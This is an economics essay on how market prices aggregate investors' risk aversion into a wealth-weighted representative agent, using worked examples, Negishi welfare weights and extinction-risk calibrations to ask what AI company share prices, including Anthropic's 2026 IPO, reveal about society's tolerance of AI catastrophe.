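# Wealth-weighted representative agents and what markets reveal about tolerance of catastrophe risk

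## The question and the concepts it needs

Economists often infer attitudes to risk from asset prices. They imagine a representative agent, a single fictional investor who consumes everything the economy consumes, and ask how much this investor would have to dislike risk to explain the observed prices. The answer is an average across investors, weighted by how much each consumes or owns. Economists could therefore infer a high tolerance of risk from prices in a society where most people are cautious but a few very rich people are bold.

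This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some developers warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and investors buy their shares anyway. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The company warned in its securities filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The sale still raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares opened 34 percent above the $83 offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed the first day 17 percent above the offer price, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Much of the gain soon disappeared, and Kiplinger's *Why Anthropic's Public Debut Could Be a Reality Check* later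 put the price at about $87.

Two months earlier, Peck (2026) had reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that an S&P analyst, when asked whether he cared about an AI apocalypse, said "No." But later that September, Lim (2026) reported in *AI safety warnings rattle tech stocks* that technology shares in the United States and Singapore had fallen after warnings from AI experts. Lim attributed the falls both to fear of existential risk and to fear that development would slow. A slowdown would hurt shareholders even without a catastrophe.

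Does society accept the risk, or do the people with the most money? Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in its offering for retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), so most of the offering was meant for larger buyers. A catastrophe would also fall on people who own no shares. Much of the money comes from companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan more than $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, though Kiplinger cautions that not all of it is for AI. In the SIEPR article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones pointed out that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person and so may take gambles that the average person would decline.

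### Attitudes to risk

Suppose a person who consumes $40,000 a year, roughly the American average, is offered a coin toss. Heads adds $4,000 to the year's consumption and tails removes $4,000. The average outcome is still $40,000, yet most people would decline the toss.

Economists explain this with a utility function, u(c), which assigns a number to how well off a person is at consumption c. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of these numbers over the possible outcomes. The theory assumes that people choose the option with the highest expected utility. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the extra utility from one more dollar of consumption. If it falls as consumption rises, losing $4,000 on tails lowers utility more than gaining $4,000 on heads raises it, so the person turns the toss down.

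A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person considers exactly as good as the gamble. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines the risk premium as the gamble's average minus this sure amount, which is the most income the person would give up to be rid of the risk. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, connected the premium to the shape of the utility function. Absolute risk aversion, the measure now in general use, is −u″(c)/u′(c), the proportional rate at which marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Multiplying it by consumption gives relative risk aversion (RRA), written γ, which describes how strongly a person dislikes a gamble over a given percentage of consumption.

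For small gambles, the premium as a share of consumption is about γ/2 times the variance of the percentage change. The coin toss above moves consumption by 10 percent either way, so the variance is 0.01. A person with γ = 1 would pay about $200 to avoid it, a person with γ = 2 would pay $400, and a person with γ = 3 would pay almost $600.

Most of the calculations in this field use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, in which γ is the same at every level of consumption:

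u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = log c when γ = 1.

Marginal utility is then c^(−γ). Under log utility an extra dollar brings a person on $40,000 ten times as much utility as it brings a person on $400,000. With γ = 2 the ratio is a hundred.

Risk tolerance is the inverse of risk aversion and also has a relative and an absolute form. Relative tolerance is 1/γ, and absolute tolerance, in dollars of consumption, is c/γ under CRRA. Suppose the person on $40,000 and the person on $400,000 both have γ = 2. Both have a relative tolerance of one half, but their absolute tolerances are $20,000 and $200,000. The richer person would pay only $40 to escape the same $4,000 coin toss, only because the toss is a smaller part of what that person has. This alone gives rich investors more influence over the price of a risk.

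Estimates of γ depend on what the researcher counts as the outcome. RRA is the percentage change in marginal utility divided by the percentage change in the outcome variable, and the economists Meyer and Meyer show that adding or omitting components of that variable can change the measured RRA by an order of magnitude. For someone with $200,000 in financial assets and future earnings worth $800,000, a 10 percent loss on the financial assets is a 2 percent loss of total wealth. If this person has γ = 5 over total wealth, a researcher who looks only at the financial assets will find γ = 1.

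### From prices to a representative agent

Suppose next year brings either a boom or a slump, with equal probability. A claim that pays $1 only in the boom costs 38 cents, and a claim that pays $1 only in the slump costs 57 cents. These amounts are called state prices. A claim that pays $1 in either case costs their sum, 95 cents.

The stochastic discount factor in each possible future state is the state price, today's value of one unit of consumption in that state, divided by the state's probability. Here it is 0.76 in the boom and 1.14 in the slump. Per unit of probability, investors pay 50% more for a dollar in the slump than in the boom, because they expect to have less in the slump and an extra dollar will be worth more to them.

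An economist can now look for a representative agent whose choices would produce these prices. With CRRA utility, the discount factor in the slump divided by the discount factor in the boom must equal the ratio of boom consumption to slump consumption, raised to the power γ. If total consumption is 18 percent lower in the slump than in the boom, a γ of about 2 fits the prices.

If the slump instead has a probability of 60 percent, the same prices imply a discount factor of 0.95 in both states, so the representative agent is indifferent to risk. Nobody can tell from the prices alone whether the investor is cautious and thinks the slump has an even chance, or is indifferent to risk and thinks it is more likely. Any attempt to infer tolerance of an AI catastrophe from share prices has this problem, because people disagree widely about how likely one is.

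The exercise also works best in complete markets, where investors can buy a claim on every possible state. Real markets lack many such claims. For example, a worker who fears that AI will eliminate her occupation cannot easily buy a contract that pays her if it does, so market prices do not fully reflect her fear.

### Counting people instead of dollars

A representative agent that matches the prices describes a market. It does not settle what a society ought to do. For that purpose economists use a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's utility into one measure of how well society does. The usual form is a sum,

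W = ω₁u(c₁) + ω₂u(c₂) + …,

in which ω is a welfare weight, the number by which a person's utility is multiplied. Unweighted utilitarianism uses equal weights: every ω is one. Market weights, also known as Negishi weights, are the weights under which a planner would choose the existing market allocation. Each equals one divided by the person's marginal utility, so under log utility a person who consumes ten times as much has ten times the weight.

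The choice of weights can reverse the planner's decision. For example, a project might give $10,000 to the person on $400,000 and take $2,000 from the person on $40,000. With log utility and equal weights, the planner rejects it because the 5 percent loss outweighs the 2.5 percent gain. With market weights, the planner approves it because the weights cancel the difference in marginal utility, leaving a comparison of roughly $10,000 against $2,000.

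### Disasters people survive, and extinction

A survivable disaster is a catastrophe that destroys much consumption but leaves people alive to hold and value assets. If an AI failure disabled payment systems and power grids and halved everyone's consumption, marginal utility with γ = 2 would be four times its normal level, and people would pay a high price beforehand for an asset that kept its value in that state. A contract that pays out after human extinction is worthless to any buyer, however much the buyer fears extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. As Peck wrote, "Existential risk is hard to hedge." One chief investment officer in her article was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures with financial consequences, which shareholders would survive.

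Some catastrophes lie in between, killing part of the population. An event certain to kill a random tenth of humanity and a 10 percent chance of extinction give each individual the same risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) has his utilitarian planner treat the two as equivalent, but concedes that many people feel instinctively that they differ, which could justify more caution about extinction. The two clearly differ for asset prices, because after the first event the surviving 90 percent of people can still trade.

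Extinction also requires a change to the utility function. In a choice between gambles that everybody survives, adding a constant to utility makes no difference, because every outcome rises by the same amount. A choice that includes death is another matter. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, which is a free choice of scale. Plain CRRA utility with γ = 2 is −1/c, a negative number at every level of consumption, so the formula would rank death above any life, however comfortable. Jones therefore adds a constant for being alive:

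u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

When γ is above one, ū is also an upper bound on utility, which approaches ū as consumption grows without limit.

To fix the size of ū one needs evidence on how people trade money against the risk of dying. The link is the value of a year of life, v(c), which is the utility of a year alive, converted into consumption and divided by yearly consumption:

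v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

Jones starts from the value of around $10 million that US studies and policymakers commonly place on a life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, this is about $250,000 per year of life. Dividing that by the average American's annual consumption of about $40,000 gives v of approximately 6, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

Since nobody sells years of life, the figure is easier to understand as a payment to remove a small risk. If v is 6, a person on $40,000 would pay about $2,400 to remove a 1 percent chance of losing one year, and far more to remove a 1 percent chance of losing all remaining years. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones derives a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

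Once v is set to 6 at average consumption, ū follows for each γ. It is 6 under log utility, 7 when γ = 2 and 6.5 when γ = 3, with average American consumption as the unit. The three versions agree about the average American and disagree about everybody else:

| Consumption per year | v(c), γ = 1 | v(c), γ = 2 | v(c), γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| $40,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $80,000 | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |

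A richer person has more to lose by dying and gets less from additional consumption, and a higher γ strengthens both effects. Both effects lower the acceptable extinction probability, which is the highest chance of extinction at which a person or planner would still take a stated gain in consumption. For small gambles, this probability is the percentage gain divided by v. For a lasting 6 percent rise in consumption, someone with v = 6 would accept at most about a 1 percent chance of extinction, and someone with v = 13 would accept less than half a percent.

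The calibration becomes unreliable far below the American average. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, v falls below one at about $11,400 a year, which would make a year of life worth less than the consumption in it. Jones, citing the economist Sherwin Rosen, notes that there are reasons to rule this out, because a person would give up that consumption to be alive to have it. Below about $5,700, v turns negative and the formula implies that life is worse than death. A great many people live on less than that, so a calculation that counts everyone in the world equally cannot simply apply the American ū to all of them.

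### Three things called "tolerance"

Writers on AI and markets use "tolerance" to mean a preference, a market price or a decision, and they can switch between these meanings within an argument without anyone noticing.

The preference is an individual's 1/γ or c/γ, as defined above, together with v(c) where death is possible. A person has this preference whether or not she owns any assets.

The market price of risk is the extra expected return that investors receive for holding an asset that does badly in bad times. It depends on their preferences, but also on their beliefs about probability, the distribution of wealth, and the range of claims that people can trade. Share prices need not fall when investors take a danger seriously. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck that the idea of AI as an existential threat may help AI companies, since governments and businesses would have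 to buy AI to defend themselves. If so, concern about the threat could raise those companies' share prices.

A social decision to proceed is an act, or a failure to act, by those with the power to stop, namely governments, company boards and voters. People can help finance AI development without approving of it. AI and large technology companies make up about 35 percent of the S&P 500 index of American shares, according to The Business Times' *AI believers hold the line after Nvidia ructions*, so a saver with an ordinary index fund has a large stake in AI without having made any judgement about it. Deliberate buyers may be uneasy too. In Channel 4 News' *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, the investor Paul Kedrosky described people who see AI shares as a chance to make money but are very nervous about what is happening. Such a buyer can reasonably think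 that the development will go ahead with or without her $1,000, and that she may as well own some of it. Her purchase is evidence of what she expects to earn if things go well, but the share price does not show whether she would vote to run the risk.

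## How trade combines investors into one representative agent

Asset prices result from trades between people who dislike risk to different degrees. If those people can trade every risk and agree about the probabilities, each person's attitude to risk affects prices in proportion to the amount of risk, in dollars, that she is willing to carry.

### Trading until valuations agree

Suppose two people each expect to consume $100,000 in a boom and $82,000 in a slump, and the two states are equally likely. One is cautious, with γ = 2, and the other is bolder, with γ = 1. A person's marginal rate of substitution is the rate at which she could swap a little consumption in one state for consumption in another without becoming better or worse off. The cautious person would give up as much as $1.49 of boom consumption for one more dollar in the slump. The bolder person would supply that dollar for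 as little as $1.22. Both gain from trading at any rate in between.

As they trade, the cautious person has more to consume in the slump, so she values an extra slump dollar less. The bolder person has less to consume in the slump, so he asks a higher price for each further slump dollar he sells. They stop trading when both value a slump dollar at $1.30 of boom consumption. The cautious person then consumes $96,600 in the boom and $84,600 in the slump, a fall of 12 percent. The bolder person consumes $103,400 in the boom and $79,400 in the slump, a fall of 23 percent.

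The same thing happens with many people and many states. Benninga and Mayshar (2000), in *Heterogeneity and Option Pricing*, write the condition for person i and state s as

pₛ = β πₛ uᵢ′(cᵢₛ)/uᵢ′(cᵢ₀),

where pₛ is the state price, πₛ is the state's probability, cᵢ₀ is the person's consumption today and β is the weight that the person gives to next year's utility. Everyone faces the same prices. If everyone also has the same β and the same probabilities, then everyone's marginal utility must change by the same factor between today and state s.

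Each person's consumption therefore depends only on the economy's total. Suppose the total is the same in two states, but one person consumes more in the first state than in the second. Somebody else must then consume less in the first. Their marginal utilities move in opposite directions between the two states, so their marginal rates of substitution differ and both can still gain from trade. In a complete market, a worker who lost her job to AI while total consumption held steady would not consume any less, because she would have insured herself beforehand. Market completeness is a very strong assumption, and the derivation below depends on it.

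### Why absolute tolerances add up

Write C for total consumption and M(C) for the common factor by which everyone's marginal utility changes. Then

uᵢ′(cᵢ) = kᵢ M(C),

where kᵢ is the person's marginal utility today, a number that is the same whichever state occurs.

Now let total consumption fall slightly. Each person's marginal utility rises in the same proportion as M. That proportional rise is also equal to the person's absolute risk aversion multiplied by her fall in consumption. Since absolute tolerance, tᵢ, is the inverse of absolute risk aversion,

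fall in cᵢ = tᵢ × (proportional rise in M).

A person with ten times the tolerance takes ten times the loss. The individual losses must sum to the economy's loss, so

fall in C = (t₁ + t₂ + …) × (proportional rise in M).

The representative agent consumes C and has marginal utility M(C). This agent's absolute tolerance, T, is therefore the sum t₁ + t₂ + …, and each person bears the fraction tᵢ/T of any small change in total consumption. *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules* (Hara, Huang and Kuzmics, 2007) credits both results to Wilson's 1968 work on syndicates, groups whose members share the payoff from a common gamble.

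If the two people with γ = 2 who consume $40,000 and $400,000 a year made up the whole economy, the richer one would bear $10 of every $11 lost. They dislike a given percentage risk equally, so each would lose the same percentage of their consumption.

With constant relative risk aversion, tᵢ is cᵢ/γᵢ. Let Γ be the RRA of the representative agent, so that T is C/Γ. Then

C/Γ = c₁/γ₁ + c₂/γ₂ + …

Dividing by total consumption gives

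1/Γ = s₁/γ₁ + s₂/γ₂ + …,

where sᵢ is person i's share of total consumption. The representative agent's relative tolerance is thus the average of individual relative tolerances, weighted by consumption. Γ itself is a harmonic mean, which is the inverse of an average of inverses, and low values of γ pull it down more than high values pull it up.

Benninga and Mayshar prove the formula differently. They write total consumption as the sum of what each person would choose to consume at a given discount factor, then work out how the discount factor must change when the total does. Their proof allows people to have different values of β. The weights are the consumption shares in the state whose price is being explained, so they can differ between a boom and a disaster.

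The derivation also needs everyone to agree on the probabilities. When people disagree, they bet against each other, and one person may consume more than another in a state simply because she thought it more likely. Wilson had argued that in such cases a group has a common preference only under linear contracts, which give each member a fixed sum plus a fixed fraction of the total. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) showed that linear contracts are sufficient for a common preference but not necessary. They are necessary for the group to have a common preference regardless of what its members believe.

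### An economy of 100 people

The following economy has 100 people in three groups and a total consumption of 100 units, so average consumption is 1 unit. If one unit is $40,000 a year, the three groups consume $10,000, $40,000 and $190,000 per person.

| Group | People | Consumption each | γ | Share of total consumption | Share of a small loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50 | 0.25 | 2 | 12.5% | 8.5% |
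| Middle | 40 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 27.1% |
| Rich | 10 | 4.75 | 1 | 47.5% | 64.4% |

The poor and the middle group together have 52.5 percent of consumption and a relative tolerance of one half. The rich have 47.5 percent and a relative tolerance of one. The formula gives

1/Γ = 0.525/2 + 0.475/1 = 0.7375,

so Γ is about 1.36. The plain average of γ over the 100 people is 1.9.

Most of the gap comes from the weights. An unweighted harmonic mean would be 1.82, only slightly below the plain average of 1.9. If the ten people with γ = 1 belonged to the poor group and everybody else had γ = 2, the plain average would still be 1.9, but Γ would be 1.95. If all 100 people had γ = 2, Γ would be 2, however unequal their consumption. Inequality makes this market more tolerant of risk than its average member only because the people who consume most also mind risk least.

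Now suppose a disaster cuts total consumption by 40 percent, from 100 to 60. The loss is too large for the small-change formula, but the trading condition still holds. Let m be the factor by which everyone's marginal utility rises. A person with γ = 1 then consumes 1/m of her normal amount, and a person with γ = 2 consumes 1/√m of hers. The total must be 60:

52.5/√m + 47.5/m = 60.

The solution is m ≈ 2.04, meaning that a unit of consumption in the disaster is worth about 2.04 times as much as a unit in normal times, per unit of probability. If everyone had γ = 1.9, m would be 2.64. The rich lose 51 percent of their consumption, falling from 4.75 to 2.33 each. Everyone else loses 30 percent, so a person in the middle group falls from 1 to 0.70 and a poor person from 0.25 to 0.175.

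An economist who took the market's figure for the attitude of a typical member would therefore greatly overestimate her tolerance of risk. Yet the figure correctly describes how much she would value an extra unit in the disaster. A person with γ = 2 who has lost only 30 percent has a marginal utility 1/0.7² times its normal level, which is again 2.04. She lost only 30 percent because she had passed part of her risk to the rich beforehand, and she paid them by consuming less in good times.

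Without this trade, a disaster that cost everybody 40 percent would make an extra unit worth 2.78 times its normal value to each of the 90 cautious people and 1.67 times to each of the rich, so no one would value it at 2.04 times. The market's tolerance is therefore a fair guide to how people would value a loss that the rich can take over from the rest. Some of the harm from an AI catastrophe, such as a collapse in profits, might be of that kind, but death and injury are not, because shareholders cannot take them over from somebody else.

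### When wealth can stand in for consumption

The weights in the formula are consumption shares, but writers often speak of a wealth-weighted average, partly because investors bring wealth to the market. The two weightings agree when everyone consumes the same fraction of their wealth. This is exactly true in the complete-market model if everyone has the same γ, β and beliefs, because each person then consumes a constant share of total consumption in every year and state.

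When people differ, the budget equation in Benninga and Mayshar relates their wealth shares to their consumption shares. A person's wealth is the market value of everything she will consume, now and later. Her wealth share is therefore an average of her present and future consumption shares, weighted by the value of total consumption in each date and state. If consumption shares stay roughly constant, wealth shares can be used in their place.

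Suppose the example economy ends after next year, when there is a 10 percent chance of the 40 percent disaster and consumption otherwise stays the same. Suppose also that people do not discount the future. The rich then own 47.0 percent of wealth, against 47.5 percent of today's consumption, and Γ rounds to 1.36 with either set of weights. If everyone instead knows that consumption will double next year, the rich will have a larger share of that larger total, so they own 52.5 percent of wealth today, and wealth weights give a Γ of 1.31. An expected AI boom could create a similar gap between the two sets of weights.

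Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues (1986), in *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty*, prove a related result for a single period in which each person has a fixed share of income. They start from prices at which each person chooses the same consumption in every state. Close to those prices, a single agent whose RRA is the income-weighted harmonic mean of individual RRAs responds to price changes almost exactly as the whole group does. They also derive bounds on the error at prices further away, and these bounds grow only slowly if people have similar attitudes to risk. The approximation therefore becomes less accurate as risks get larger, and is least accurate for disasters.

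Wealth here means a claim on all future consumption, including consumption paid for with wages. Weighting people by their shareholdings alone would give too little weight to those who live mainly on wages and none to those who live entirely on them.

### How far one agent can represent everyone

Rubinstein (1974), in *An aggregation theorem for securities markets*, found conditions under which the same representative agent sets prices however wealth is distributed. Benninga and Mayshar call such conditions extremely restrictive. In the leading case, each person's absolute tolerance is a constant plus b times consumption, with the same b for everyone. Moving a dollar from one person to another then lowers the first person's tolerance by b and raises the second's by the same amount. Total tolerance does not change, so prices do not change either. People who all have the same constant γ meet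 this condition, with b equal to 1/γ.

The example economy does not meet this condition. Moving one unit of consumption from a rich person to someone in the middle group removes one unit of tolerance and adds only half a unit. If a tax equalised consumption without changing attitudes, Γ would rise from 1.36 to 1.82.

Constantinides (1982), in *Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers and without Demand Aggregation*, showed that even when the people in a complete market are very different, prices look as though they came from the preferences of one representative agent. But an economist constructs this agent from a particular set of endowments, and it will give the wrong prices if those endowments change. For this reason Benninga and Mayshar use the narrower term "pricing-representative". An economist can use the agent to describe today's prices, but she can't assume that the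 same agent is suitable for evaluating a policy that changes who receives the income from AI, because the policy changes the agent.

The same difficulty arises when a group must choose between two gambles and divide the payoff among its members. *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* considers all the combinations of expected utility that the members could reach by dividing each gamble efficiently. For groups outside the linear-tolerance family, the two gambles' sets of combinations can cross almost anywhere. Which gamble is better for the group then depends on how the payoff is divided, so the group has no attitude to risk until its members have agreed on a division.

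### Why the representative agent becomes bolder as the economy grows

In the example economy, Γ changes with total consumption even though each person's γ is constant. A rich person with γ = 1 gains more than the others in percentage terms when the economy grows and loses more when it shrinks. Her share of consumption therefore rises and falls with the total, and so does the weight on her low γ.

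| Total consumption | Share of the rich | Γ | Value of an extra unit | Value if Γ had stayed at 1.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 1.77 | 36 | 23 |
| 60 | 39% | 1.44 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 47.5% | 1.36 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 59% | 1.26 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 79% | 1.12 | 0.060 | 0.044 |

Benninga and Mayshar prove that this happens whenever people have different constant values of γ. As total consumption grows without limit, Γ approaches the lowest γ in the population, and as consumption shrinks towards zero, Γ approaches the highest. Hara and colleagues extend the result to people whose own RRA falls, or stays level, as they consume more. They also show that when each person's γ is constant, a 1 percent rise in total consumption raises 1/Γ by about 0.01 × Γ × the variance of people's relative tolerances, again weighted by consumption.

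The effect is slow at ordinary rates of growth. Ten years at 2 percent a year would lower Γ in the example from 1.36 to 1.33. It would matter more if AI multiplied consumption several times over. The model then predicts that prices would mainly reflect the attitudes of the boldest people, even if nobody had become bolder.

This prediction depends on the form of utility. Under constant relative risk aversion, one type of person typically ends up with almost everything. Guasoni and Weber (2025), in *General equilibrium with unhedgeable fundamentals and heterogeneous agents*, instead assume constant absolute risk aversion, so a person's risk tolerance in dollars does not change with her consumption. In their complete-market benchmark, no one's economic weight disappears over time.

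A changing Γ matters most for the price of large losses. In the table, after a fall to 60, a unit is worth 2.04, and an economist who held Γ constant would value it at 2.00. After a 90 percent fall, it is worth 36, and the economist would value it at 23. Benninga and Mayshar use this pattern to explain why put options that pay only if the market falls a long way cost more than the standard Black–Scholes formula predicts. That formula requires a representative agent with constant RRA. Hara and colleagues cite an estimate by Aït-Sahalia and Lo, who inferred the representative agent's RRA from option prices and found that, at almost every level of consumption, it falls as consumption rises. The theory predicts this pattern, but the estimate is weak support for this particular explanation because Benninga and Mayshar show that disagreement about probabilities would also make these options expensive.

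The model fits average returns on shares less well. In a survey that Hara and colleagues cite, the median RRA was about 7, the top 5 percent of people had 33 or more, and the bottom 5 percent had 1.3 or less. Using these figures, they calculate that shares should return roughly 2 percent a year more than safe assets when total consumption is very low, and about 0.07 percent more when it is very high. Tran and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Behavior of Savings and Asset Prices*, report an actual premium of 5.4 percent for the United States between 1970 and 1998. Differences in risk aversion make this premium even harder to explain, because they make the representative agent less risk-averse as the economy grows. Something outside this simple model, such as fear of rare disasters or gaps in insurance, must account for much of the premium.

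Tran and Zeckhauser show that if people differ enough, the representative agent can have a stronger motive to save for bad times than the most prudent member of the population. When the economy shrinks, each unit of consumption becomes more valuable and Γ rises, and both effects strengthen this motive. An economist who saw low interest rates might therefore conclude that the public was extremely worried about the future, when the rates came from risk-sharing between people who were only moderately worried.

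### When people cannot insure

Real people cannot insure most of their income, so it matters how much of the aggregation result survives without complete markets. For small, gradual risks much of it does. Grossman and Shiller (1981), in *Consumption Correlation and Risk Measurement in Economies with Non-Traded Assets*, the working paper behind their 1982 article, start from a single investor who can freely trade an asset. She adjusts her holding until the asset's expected excess return, which is its return above that of another traded asset such as a safe bond, satisfies

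expected excess return = γᵢ × covariance of the excess return with her consumption growth.

Multiplying both sides by cᵢ/γᵢ turns the right-hand side into a covariance with the change in her consumption in dollars. These covariances can be added up over all investors. After dividing by total tolerance, the result is

expected excess return = Γ × covariance of the excess return with total consumption growth,

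with the same consumption-weighted Γ as before. A person's private misfortunes drop out of the sum if they have nothing to do with the asset's return. The result therefore holds even though nobody can sell a claim on her future wages, and even if people have different information about returns, provided that they all observe total consumption and the current value of Γ.

The proof assumes that consumption and asset prices move continuously. Over a very short time, each person's consumption then changes only a little, so her marginal utility is approximately linear over that change. This approximation fails in a sudden disaster, when consumption jumps.

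Suppose everyone has γ = 2 and normally consumes 1, and a disaster cuts total consumption by 40 percent. If everyone loses 40 percent, marginal utility rises to 2.78 times its normal level. Suppose instead that half the people lose 80 percent and the other half lose nothing, and that nobody can predict who will be hit or insure against it. Marginal utility then rises to 25 times its normal level for those hit and stays unchanged for the rest, so the average is 13 times normal. Before the disaster, people would pay 13 times its probability, in units of consumption, for a claim to one unit if it happens. An economist who knew only that total consumption would fall by 40 percent would need a representative agent with an RRA of about 5 to explain that price, although everyone's RRA is 2.

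If marginal utility were a straight line, it would average 1.8 times its normal level in both cases, and the distribution of the loss would not matter. The straight line is a good approximation for a total loss of 1 percent, because marginal utility then actually averages 1.0203 times its normal level if everyone shares the loss and 1.0206 times if it falls on half the population.

Constantinides and Duffie (1996), in *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers*, model an economy in which people suffer lasting wage shocks that they cannot insure against. Asset prices in this economy depend on both average consumption growth and how much that growth varies between people. If the variation increases in bad times, investors demand more compensation for holding shares. This would apply to AI if the same event lowered share prices and put part of the workforce out of work. Market prices would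 then make society look less tolerant of risk than its members are.

Exclusion from the market can have the opposite effect. Suppose everyone in the example economy loses 40 percent in the disaster, but only the ten rich people can trade claims on it. The rich have γ = 1, so they value a unit in the disaster at 1.67 times its normal value, and an economist would infer an RRA of 1. The other 90 people, who have γ = 2, would not influence the price, even though they account for more than half of consumption. Benninga and Mayshar recall Mayshar's 1977 argument that when some potential investors hold none of an asset, its price depends on who they are and why they stay out. Incomplete markets can therefore bias the inferred tolerance in either direction, depending on who bears the uninsured losses and who can trade.

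The earlier examples all had a representative agent, even if a misleading one, but Guasoni and Weber study a market that has none. People with different attitudes trade a stock and a safe asset, and the growth rate of the stock's dividends fluctuates. These fluctuations affect everyone, but people can hedge against them only imperfectly with the stock, because no one can buy a claim on the growth rate itself. As a result, people's marginal utilities no longer change by a common factor, and each person's consumption depends on the whole history of past shocks, not just on total consumption.

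People try to make up for the missing claim by lending and borrowing. Those whose attitudes or wealth are furthest from the average have the most reason to do this, and their consumption becomes the most volatile. They receive higher expected consumption in return for the extra risk, while people close to the average receive less. The unhedgeable risk lowers the interest rate in proportion to the variance of attitudes and wealth across the population, so it would have no effect on the rate if everyone were alike.

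Guasoni and Weber derive these formulas by assuming that the unhedgeable risk is small. They argue that if it were large, people would create a security to trade it. This argument is reasonable for many business risks, but less convincing for an AI catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the sellers of insurance, because a security that nobody could pay out on would not hedge the risk.

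## The welfare weights implied by market prices

In a complete market whose participants agree about probabilities, one can also picture the representative agent as a planner who uses market weights to divide total consumption among them. Anyone who treats this agent's choices as society's adopts those weights, often without noticing.

### Negishi's theorem

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which every consumer buys the best bundle she can afford, every firm maximises its profit, and supply meets demand. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that such an equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is inversely proportional to her marginal utility of income.

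To see why, consider a planner who has a fixed amount of consumption to divide and wants the largest possible value of

ω₁u₁(c₁) + ω₂u₂(c₂) + …

The planner keeps moving dollars towards whoever has the highest weighted marginal utility, and stops when

ω₁u₁′(c₁) = ω₂u₂′(c₂) = …

If the market has already settled what everyone consumes, the planner will leave that division alone only if

ωᵢ = 1/uᵢ′(cᵢ).

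Multiplying all the weights by the same number makes no difference. With these weights, a dollar is worth the same to the planner no matter who receives it.

Negishi starts with the planner's weights and looks for a set that produces a market equilibrium. Any set of weights gives a best division and a set of prices that go with it. These prices meet every condition of an equilibrium except that some people would consume more than they could pay for and others less. Negishi lowers the weights of the first group, raises those of the second, and uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some set of weights balances every budget. Suppose two people with log utility own $40,000 and $400,000. A planner with equal weights would give each $220,000, which is $180,000 more than the first person can afford. The budgets balance only when the weights are 1/11 and 10/11, which are the two people's shares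 of wealth.

The proof assumes that marginal utility does not increase with consumption and that production has no increasing returns to scale. The second assumption is doubtful for AI because a model costs the same to train no matter how many people use it.

When the future is uncertain, the same weights apply in every state, because trade makes everyone's marginal utility change by the same factor between states. In the example economy of the previous section, the weights in normal times are 4.75 for a rich person, 1 for someone in the middle group and 0.0625 for a poor person. A planner with these weights would divide what is left after the 40 percent disaster exactly as the market does, and would value an extra unit at its market price.

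The representative agent's utility from total consumption is therefore the highest weighted sum of individual utilities that the planner can reach with that total. The agent changes when endowments change, as Constantinides found, because new endowments lead to new marginal utilities and so to new weights.

### How large the weights are

With constant relative risk aversion, marginal utility is c^(−γ), so the market weight is c^γ. The weight is proportional to consumption under log utility (γ = 1) and to the square of consumption when γ = 2. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Negishi's article remarks that the greatest weight goes to the desires of those who need goods and services least.

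These weights are easy to confuse with the consumption shares used to average risk tolerance across people. The table compares a rich person in the example economy with a poor one.

| Rich person's figure divided by poor person's | Rich γ = 1, poor γ = 2 | Everyone γ = 1 | Everyone γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, c | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Absolute risk tolerance, c/γ | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Market weight, c^γ | 76 | 19 | 361 |

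The market weight multiplies a person's utility in the planner's sum. A higher γ reduces a person's risk tolerance and widens the gap between the weights of rich and poor people.

If everyone has relative risk aversion of γ = 2, so does the representative agent, and market prices correctly reflect how much each person dislikes a gamble over a given percentage of consumption. But as a social planner, the same agent would accept a loss of 360 units of utility to a poor person for a gain of one unit to a rich person. Finding that the rich are no more tolerant of risk than the poor would therefore remove one objection to using market prices to guide social decisions, but the welfare weights would still be unequal.

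The poor are half the population in the example, so they would have half the total weight if everyone counted equally. They have 3.4 percent of the total market weight with the original values of γ, and 1.2 percent if everyone has γ = 2.

The ratio of 76 is less secure than the ratio of 361 because it depends on an extra assumption. When two people have different values of γ, comparing their marginal utilities requires choosing a level of consumption at which an extra dollar would bring them the same utility. The example sets this level at $40,000 by measuring consumption in units of $40,000. If the level were $10,000, the ratio would be 19, and if it were $190,000, the ratio would be 361.

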